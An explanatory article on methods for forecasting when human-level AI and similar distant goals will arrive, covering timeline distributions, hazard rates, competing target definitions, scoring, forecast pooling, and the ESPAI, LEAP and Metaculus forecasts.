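# How to forecast when distant technological goals such as human-level AI will be reached

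## What a timing forecast has to state

A timing forecast estimates when something will happen. For a bridge or a new airliner, engineers can add up the work that remains. They can't do that for more distant goals. Nobody yet knows, for example, how to build AI that matches people at every task, or how to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which remaining life expectancy grows by at least one year per calendar year. People still want dates for such goals because governments have to decide when to write rules and investors have to decide how long to wait for a return.

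Published forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Half a year earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel put "artificial general intelligence" at 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Some of that gap is real disagreement about AI, and the rest arises because the two groups were forecasting different goals and attached different conditions to their dates.

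### Distributions, medians and tails

A careful forecaster gives a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the year of arrival. Forecasters usually summarize it with the median year, by which they think the technology is as likely as not to have arrived. The tails are the years far from the median on either side. For distant goals, the late tail is much longer than the early one, because arrival can't be in the past but may take centuries or never happen.

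In the research group Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's timeline for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided the distribution by US presidential term, which gave 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A planner who hears "2030" and prepares only for the next term has picked the most likely term but still has about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Ord adds that most people take a named year as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened, rather than as a median.

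A timeline is also hard to use without the date it was made, because forecasters revise their estimates. In a November 2026 update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that roughly this kind of AI would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's earlier figure had been below 27%. The main reason for the change was a new report from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on how much AI was already speeding up AI research.

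### Conditions

Most timelines hold only under some assumption. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told the researchers they surveyed to assume, for one question, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A delay caused by a world war that closed the laboratories would therefore not make the respondents' forecasts wrong.

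Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their group, the AI Futures Project, was vague about this until August 2026, when it admitted in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its documentation implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had assumed none. It now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who expects regulation to slow development would therefore expect later dates.

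A condition can also hide in the form of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its panel how likely AGI was before 2100, and the median expert answered 80%. It then asked for the year, supposing that AGI does come before 2100. The median answer was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% on these answers, and even odds do not come until the later 2050s. (This treats the panel's medians as if one person had given them all, so it is rough.)

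### Hazard rates

Thinking about a timeline one year at a time often helps. The hazard rate is the chance that the goal is reached in a particular year if it has not been reached earlier. If the rate is a constant $h$, the chance of reaching the goal within $n$ years is $1-(1-h)^n$.

At a constant rate of 2% a year, the chance that the goal has not been reached after $n$ years is $0.98^n$. This falls to one half at the median wait, $n=\ln 0.5/\ln 0.98\approx 34$ years. The mean wait is longer, 50 years, because the possible very long waits raise it, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 5 years to about 114. If 34 years pass without success and the rate is still 2%, the median is still about 34 years away.

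In practice, hazard rates change over time. A large increase in investment might raise the rate, and a collapse in funding might lower it. The forecaster can still find the chance of arrival within a given period by multiplying together each year's chance of non-arrival and subtracting the product from one.

### Defining the target

This arithmetic doesn't help if two forecasters are predicting different events. Grace and colleagues used two targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people can and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists once machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, they told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". The two median dates were about seventy years apart, although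 one would expect them to be similar because occupations consist of tasks.

The initials HLMI do not always mean the same thing. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), part of the sample got a looser target, "human-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that collectively beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2016 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, showed how many parts of such a definition can vary. His version required a machine to match the median worker in 95% of US occupations, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He suggested that someone who cares about the job market might ask for only 70% of occupations but require the machine to cost no more than a human worker, while someone who fears losing control of AI might pick a few occupations,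 such as AI research and computer security, and ignore cost.

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined even more loosely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions, from doing most economically valuable work to automating scientific research. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a strict definition for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

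Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser later conceded, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. It is also hard to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that even if AI outperformed people in a wide range of jobs, it would be far from obvious what makes the resulting change "comparable". Ord's version is somewhat easier to check. He defines it as AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038.

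Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. This is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it and fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a SAR precisely enough to compute with. Using only 1% of the company's computing power, it must match a research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the company's top researcher at choosing experiments and learning from them. It must also be able to take over all the coding, using no more than 5% of that computing power. HLMI, read literally, includes wiring houses, which a SAR need not be able to do. One forecaster can therefore give a much earlier date for SAR than another gives for HLMI without the two disagreeing.

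### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that a date alone could refer to. A capability exists once some system has it, perhaps only inside the company that built it. It is deployed when widely used products or workflows include it. Society changes when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, and economists mostly forecast when society will change. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be right.

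How long the stages take is disputed. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord compared a newly trained superintelligent system to a brilliant new graduate, who is fit for any entry-level job but lacks the experience a chief executive needs. He guessed that the system might need another six months to 20 years to do senior-level work, depending on the job.

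HLMI, FAOL and SAR all belong to the capability stage. LEAP's AGI is partly about deployment, since the system must be on sale, and transformative AI concerns social change. Even specialists confuse these stages. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL in their summary as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's wording ruled that out. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents misread it the same way.

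### Resolution criteria and scores

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. They matter because major thresholds such as AGI have no sharp boundary. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley, though hikers who walk into it cannot say exactly when they entered. One remedy is to define the threshold by a list of concrete tests. Sarma and colleagues warn that this narrows the target and makes it easier to reach, which probably makes the dates on prediction platforms earlier than those in surveys.

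LEAP counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panel agrees that it has. This avoids a checklist, but forecasts that depend on judges' votes are easy to misread. In another LEAP question, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. That figure is a predicted share of votes, not a 23% chance that the scenario happens. The Institute reworded its report after critics pointed out the difference, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post.

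Once a question has resolved, the standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Scores are averaged over many questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% to every question gives an average of 0.25.

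Scoring forecasts against outcomes works well for next month's election but badly for AGI by 2050. A forecaster who gives even odds of AGI by 2050 may have to wait until 2051 for a score, and the Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not AGI has arrived. The years without AGI before then provide little evidence about which forecaster is right. If one forecaster assumes a hazard rate of 5% a year (a median of about 14 years) and another assumes 2% (about 34 years), ten years without AGI favour the slower forecast by only 1.36 to 1, the ratio of $0.98^{10}$ to $0.95^{10}$.

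Scores can favor the less accurate forecasters for decades. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a true chance of 2% a year. Until it happens, people who say 0% have the better record. If it happens in the fiftieth year, the yearly Brier scores add up to 0.98 for those who said 2% and 1.00 for those who said 0%, so the correct forecasters finish slightly ahead after trailing for 49 years.

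Sempere cites one encouraging result, a Brier score of 0.07 for experts who forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead. But such variables usually don't change. If only 8% of the possible changes happened, someone who gave every change an 8% probability would also score 0.07 without knowing which ones would happen.

### Pooling forecasts

Planners often combine several forecasts because they have so little feedback to show which forecasters to trust. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities for each year: $P(t)=\sum_i w_i P_i(t)$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to one. If one forecaster gives a 60% chance by 2035 and another gives 10%, equal weights give a pooled chance of 35%.

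The medians do not combine in the same way. Suppose both people made their forecasts at the end of 2026 and assumed constant hazard rates, about 9.7% a year for the first and 1.2% for the second.

| By the end of | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| 2043 | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 2060 | 97% | 33% | 65% |

The two medians, 2033 and 2086, average about 2060, but the pooled median is 2043. The first forecaster is almost certain of arrival by 2060, and that alone puts nearly half of the pooled probability before that year.

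Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, then averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year, a method called linear pooling. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tried the alternatives on the same data. Averaging years instead of probabilities doesn't work, because a few very large answers dominate the mean. For a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Taking the median respondent's probability for each year is workable but gives a narrower distribution than the linear pool, and Adamczewski had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He was more confident about how to present the results, and urged people to quote two points of the distribution, such as the 20% and 80% years, instead of only the median.

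Forecasters estimate these probabilities in several ways. They survey AI researchers or consult panels of experienced forecasters, prediction platforms and markets. They extend measured trends and build models that estimate dates from computing power and research effort. Some look at how long comparable goals took, while others reason from the problems that remain unsolved. Forecasters can also break a distant goal into questions about earlier events it depends on, which resolve soon enough for them to learn from the answers.

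## Surveys of AI researchers

An obvious way to forecast when human-level AI will arrive is to ask the people who build AI. Survey teams have done this since at least 2009. The largest and longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which is the source of the HLMI and FAOL questions. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

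### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts invites every researcher who published at least one paper in the past year at certain leading venues, provided it can find their address. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years.

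Each respondent sees a random subset of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one on full automation of labor (FAOL). Because the assignment is random, a large difference between two such groups must come from the questions rather than from differences between the people.

Respondents are also randomly assigned one of two forms of the timing questions. Half get fixed probabilities and estimate in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed years and estimate the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for FAOL). Each person keeps the same form throughout, and both forms give three points on that person's timeline.

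To turn the points into a curve, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a standard family of curves that start at zero and have a long late tail, with density

$$f(t)=\frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}},$$

where $t$ is the number of years from the survey, $k$ sets the shape and $\theta$ stretches the curve along the time axis. If $F(t)$ is the chance of arrival within $t$ years, and the respondent's three answers are probabilities $p_i$ at years $t_i$, the fit chooses the $k$ and $\theta$ that make $\sum_i (p_i-F(t_i))^2$ as small as possible.

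For HLMI in 2023, the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question were 5, 20 and 50 years. Someone who gave exactly those answers would get a curve with $k\approx1.5$ and $\theta\approx17$, which reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50. This curve fits well, but others fit badly because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. Surprisingly, the average barely changed when Adamczewski substituted curves that match all three answers exactly.

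The last step is to combine everyone's curves in a linear pool. The survey's "50% date" is the year when the pooled probability crosses one half, and it need not match any respondent's view. When Adamczewski plotted individual views on whether FAOL would be feasible by 2080 or 2100, they fell into two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. An average near the middle reflects the relative size of the two clusters, and few people in either think the chance is about even. Opinion on HLMI is less polarised but still very broad. Across both targets, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

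In the published charts, the narrow shaded band around the average curve shows only how precisely the survey has measured the average. A band that held 95% of the individual researchers' curves would cover almost the whole chart.

### The dates since 2016

Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three rounds. Those for the fourth come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Round | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
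|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059. Cleaner data and small changes to the code later moved it by a year.)

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round of ESPAI in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and then removed people it had invited by mistake. Its website listed no newer round as of late November 2026, so the latest ESPAI forecasts are two years old and predate most of the recent advances in AI.

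Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop are time that passed, and the other 19 are a change of opinion. The expected date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, thirteen between 2022 and 2023, and five between 2023 and 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Adding four venues to the invitation list doesn't explain the thirteen-year shift, because authors from those venues gave much the same answers as authors from the original two.

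Researchers have moved their forecasts later as well as earlier. Their date for full automation of labor (FAOL) became 28 years later between 2016 and 2022. Of the 18 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had later dates by 2023 and 3 had earlier ones. Even between 2022 and 2023, when the FAOL date became much earlier, the dates for 32 such tasks became only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them became later.

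Comparing rounds is also difficult because each one mostly asks different people, so the average can change without anybody changing their mind. The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, led by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, avoided this by resurveying people who had answered in 2016. As a group, they had put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2062, and three years later they put it at 2076. Researchers surveyed for the first time gave 2060 for a looser target, human-level machine intelligence.

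The fourteen-year shift in Zhang's small panel was not statistically significant and may be noise. The thirteen-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is based on far more people. Grace and colleagues tested it on the respondents who were given fixed probabilities, and found that a difference that large would occur about once in 10,000 tries if opinion had not changed.

Comparisons between different surveys are riskier still. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the roughly 550 people they contacted, 170 answered. Their median year for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2040, two decades earlier than the date from the 2016 ESPAI.

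ESPAI's dates may be later than Müller and Bostrom's because the surveys differed, not because researchers lost confidence. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, whereas ESPAI asks about machines that beat people at every task, and more cheaply. Müller and Bostrom also reported the median of the years people named instead of averaging probability curves, as ESPAI does. Many of the people they surveyed had chosen to attend a conference on AGI, and such people probably take early dates more seriously than most. Finally, they asked only for years at fixed probabilities, and ESPAI's results suggest that this alone can make the dates much earlier.

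### How much the form of the question matters

In the 2023 round, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The fixed-years question also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

The effect is visible in the raw answers, without any curve-fitting. The median answer was 20 years when respondents were asked when the chance would reach 50%. When they were asked for the chance within 20 years, the median was only 30%, and it did not reach 50% until the 40-year question. For the narrower target of automating retail sales work, the median answer in the fixed-years group was a 50% chance by 2043. In the other group, about 85% of respondents expected a 50% chance before 2043.

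Nobody knows which form gives more accurate dates. Grace and colleagues weight the two equally, so their headline 2023 figure of 24 years falls between two quite different answers.

This affects the forecast date much more than how that date changes between surveys. AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical, so any bias from combining the answers should be roughly the same each time. Even the later of the two answers from 2023, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. We can therefore be fairly confident that researchers' forecasts became earlier, but much less confident about whether they moved to 2040 or to 2057.

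### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger and harder to justify, because the two targets are nearly the same. The 50% dates were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. In the fixed-years form of the 2023 survey, the median probability of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents gave later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they suggest several possible explanations. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so those who expect a disaster could reasonably give later dates for FAOL.

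In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the average curve for HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, the same year the curve for FAOL reaches 50%. If disruption accounted for the whole difference, respondents would be giving it roughly a 3-in-8 chance of delaying automation past 2110 ($1-50/80$). For 2051, the implied chance is above 60%, since the FAOL curve has reached 20% by then and the HLMI curve a little over 50%. Some respondents may be that pessimistic, but it is hard to believe that the average respondent is.

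Another possible explanation is that people picture physical work when they read "occupation" but forget it when they read "task". The other answers don't support this very well. Respondents thought that AI would be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years. They also seem to think that jobs like their own will be automated last. When asked for an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often gave answers in computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77).

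The order of the questions could also matter. Before they reached FAOL, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well have made them more cautious about all jobs. Or respondents may have misread FAOL as requiring adoption.

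The HLMI date agrees better than the FAOL date with the rest of the survey, though that doesn't necessarily settle which is more accurate. The latest date for any of the 39 narrower tasks was 27 years away, for solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Respondents also estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it, and extending that rate forward gave a median of 19 years. The FAOL date, 93 years away, is far from all of these.

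But forecasts can agree without being accurate. A list of 39 tasks leaves out most of what people do at work, and if thinking about particular jobs makes people notice obstacles they miss when asked about "every task", the later date is better considered. Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of the same question and pools the answers. Taking the median respondent's probability for each year, he gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also allows that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable". The purist has a good case, because the forecast moves by half a century when the question asks about occupations instead of tasks.

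Articles that give a date from the survey usually give only the one for HLMI, which is earlier than the one for FAOL. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took its survey, and about 10% responded in 2024. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that results from such a small share are of doubtful value, especially if researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey.

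AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods (2025) responds to the concern that the people who answer its surveys are unrepresentative. The response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26% but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so recipients had little reason to expect questions about catastrophe. AI Impacts also pays respondents and sends many reminders to bring in people who don't much care about the subject. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page.

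For that round, AI Impacts also looked up many of the people who did not reply. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. A balanced sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

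These checks are better than those in most surveys and make a gross distortion unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one. AI Impacts can look up where a non-respondent studied but not when that person expects HLMI. Its strongest argument is that people who had barely thought about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median risk of human extinction, or a similar disaster, as the whole sample. That argument concerns the risk figures, and it doesn't exclude the possibility that people excited by fast progress were more willing to answer questions about the future of AI. People who are optimistic about a field are also more likely to enter it, a related problem that Sarma and colleagues raise and that even a full response rate wouldn't fix.

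The most important gap in the sample is probably the staff of the leading AI companies, who see new systems months before anyone else. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks they are underrepresented because their employers publish less and less at the venues where it finds people to invite.

Surveys that included more researchers from frontier AI companies would probably produce earlier dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the American public. Over half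 of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of the public. The study doesn't show how far Anthropic's staff differ from other AI researchers.

It is less clear whether giving company staff more weight would produce a better date. They know more about the newest systems, but they also chose to work at companies whose stated purpose is to build very advanced AI, and many will be richer if it arrives soon.

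### A small poll from October 2026

The news site Cybernews ran a more recent online poll from 1 to 9 October 2026 among 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of them said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% said it would never come. In total, about two-thirds thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years.

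Part of the difference between this result and ESPAI's 2042 may reflect a real shift toward earlier dates, as AI improved enormously between December 2024 and October 2026. But Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Such a system need not be able to wire a house, cost less than a worker, or outperform people at everything. A researcher could therefore consistently answer that AGI "already exists" and expect HLMI in the 2040s.

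The sample is also small. The 22.3% is 23 people out of 103, and even if those 103 had been drawn at random from all AI researchers, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. The poll is decent evidence that a real minority of researchers now think some form of AGI has already been achieved, but we can't infer from it how far the ESPAI date for HLMI would have moved.

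### Opinion and forecasting skill

Surveys are good at showing what a field thinks, which is useful because people often misjudge it, including those who work in the field. In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI. Only 10% said "a lot". Yet among those who estimated when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, about one in seven said within 7 years and about one in seven said 50 years or more. These figures contradict any claim that experts agree on an early or a late date. Because ESPAI repeats the same questions, it can also show when opinion shifts and by roughly how much.

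Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that speed up or slow down a technology. An AI researcher may not know, for example, how much money investors will supply in 2035. AI Impacts itself regards the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. It still defends the surveys, arguing that every policy already rests on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess.

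Consistency is a modest test of forecasting skill that doesn't require waiting for HLMI. A competent forecaster should give about the same timeline whether asked for years or for probabilities, and about the same date for two nearly identical events. As a group, AI researchers give timelines that differ by a factor of two in the first case and dates that differ by more than half a century in the second. ESPAI's design also makes it hard to identify the respondents who would do better. AI Impacts releases the answers without names and draws a new sample for each round, so the public data contain no individual track records, and the average weights careful and careless forecasters equally.

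## Forecaster panels, prediction platforms and markets

People with a proven record of forecasting other things might predict when human-level AI will arrive better than AI researchers can, even if they know less about AI. In forecasting tournaments, contestants assign probabilities to possible outcomes, such as a candidate winning an election, and the organisers score these forecasts once the outcomes are known. Superforecasters are people with top records in these tournaments, which have mostly been about geopolitics.

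Forecasting skill is real over short periods. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is a large advantage, but 2050 is about 29 times as far away as 300 days.

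Forecasters with excellent records have disagreed widely about AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, compares two groups that used the same definition of AGI. In a 2022 tournament, the median forecast of 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a group of especially successful forecasters, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which probably explains part of the difference. Samotsvety had also studied AI much more closely. That may have made its members better informed, or the people who chose to study AI may have been those who already expected a lot from it, and we can't tell which from their records on elections and wars.

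The usual habits of good forecasters may also work badly for AI. Over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the case at hand. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) suggests that people who follow one big idea, such as the observation that AI improves predictably with more computing power, may forecast AI better. Some of the experts interviewed for the post see no anomaly. AI's abilities tend to improve together, so underestimating many of them between 2022 and 2026 could amount to one mistake rather than dozens.

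### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts the same questions to specialists and superforecasters. The Institute has surveyed the panel about once a month since June 2025 and plans to continue until 2028. At launch the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the American public answer for comparison.

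*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the full wording of the questions, most of which concern things that somebody will eventually measure. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. If no statistic can settle a question, the panel later votes on the answer. Panellists also explain their answers, and their explanations in the first three surveys total 1.7 million words.

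LEAP keeps its panellists between surveys, so the Forecasting Research Institute can see individuals change their minds, which AI Impacts can't do because it surveys a new sample each round. In the eighth survey (Wave 8), from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Institute repeated a question from the first, asking panellists to rank AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. On that scale, 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 is a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which are small changes for nine months in which AI advanced quickly.

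So far, forecasts have differed little by kind of expertise. The Institute compared the four groups of experts on every early question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This seems to conflict with the interviews in which Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. But only 20 of LEAP's industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

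Forecasting skill hasn't made much difference to LEAP's date for AGI either. In Wave 8, the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

Both years leave out the 20% chance of no such agreement this century, so the overall chance reaches 50% later. If $F(t)$ is the chance of AGI by year $t$, given that it comes before 2100, the overall chance is $0.8\,F(t)$, which reaches 50% when $F(t)=0.5/0.8=62.5\%$. The experts put $F$ at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those years, the overall median is about 2057.

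| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 | about 62% | about 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the superforecasters' answers are spread out in the same way, their overall median is about 2054. Neither group gives a date by which AGI is 90% likely, since the overall chance never rises above 80% this century.

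### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The 23% for "rapid" progress came from LEAP's first survey, in which the Institute described three versions of the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the rapid version, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each version as the best match for reality. The 23% is therefore a predicted share of votes, although the Institute first reported it as a probability.

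Critics pointed out that a vote share and a probability can be very different. One panellist might be sure that opinion in 2030 will be divided, with 23% of the panel choosing "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance of progress so spectacular that everyone chooses "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to choose it. Both could answer 23%, although the first thinks there is almost no chance that "rapid" wins the vote. The average answer therefore can't be converted into a chance of rapid progress.

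A member of the Institute's team defended the format, saying that it gives the Institute something to score when no measurement could settle the matter, and that it relies on a large group judging better than most individuals. But the Institute accepted that it had misdescribed the result, and it had corrected its report by early December 2025.

Another complaint was that even in the "slow" scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 would still have to choose "slow". The Institute replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond either end of the range, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This reading makes the wording defensible, but it also means that people with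 very different views of AI gave the same answer.

Wave 8's AGI question avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities. A vote will decide that question too, but the Institute asked directly for the probability that a majority would agree, so the 80% is a probability.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that lets anyone make forecasts and combines them into one. Its combined forecasts have a good record on political and economic events in the near future. About 1,900 people have forecast when someone will announce "the first general AI system", which means a single system that can do four things:

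- pass a two-hour Turing test by text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine;
- put together a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

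The target has become slightly easier. An older wording, preserved in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also required at least 75% in every exam subject. That minimum was gone by February 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* copied the page. Under the older rules, the question could resolve without a full demonstration, through either a credible statement from the developer that its system could meet the criteria or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts.

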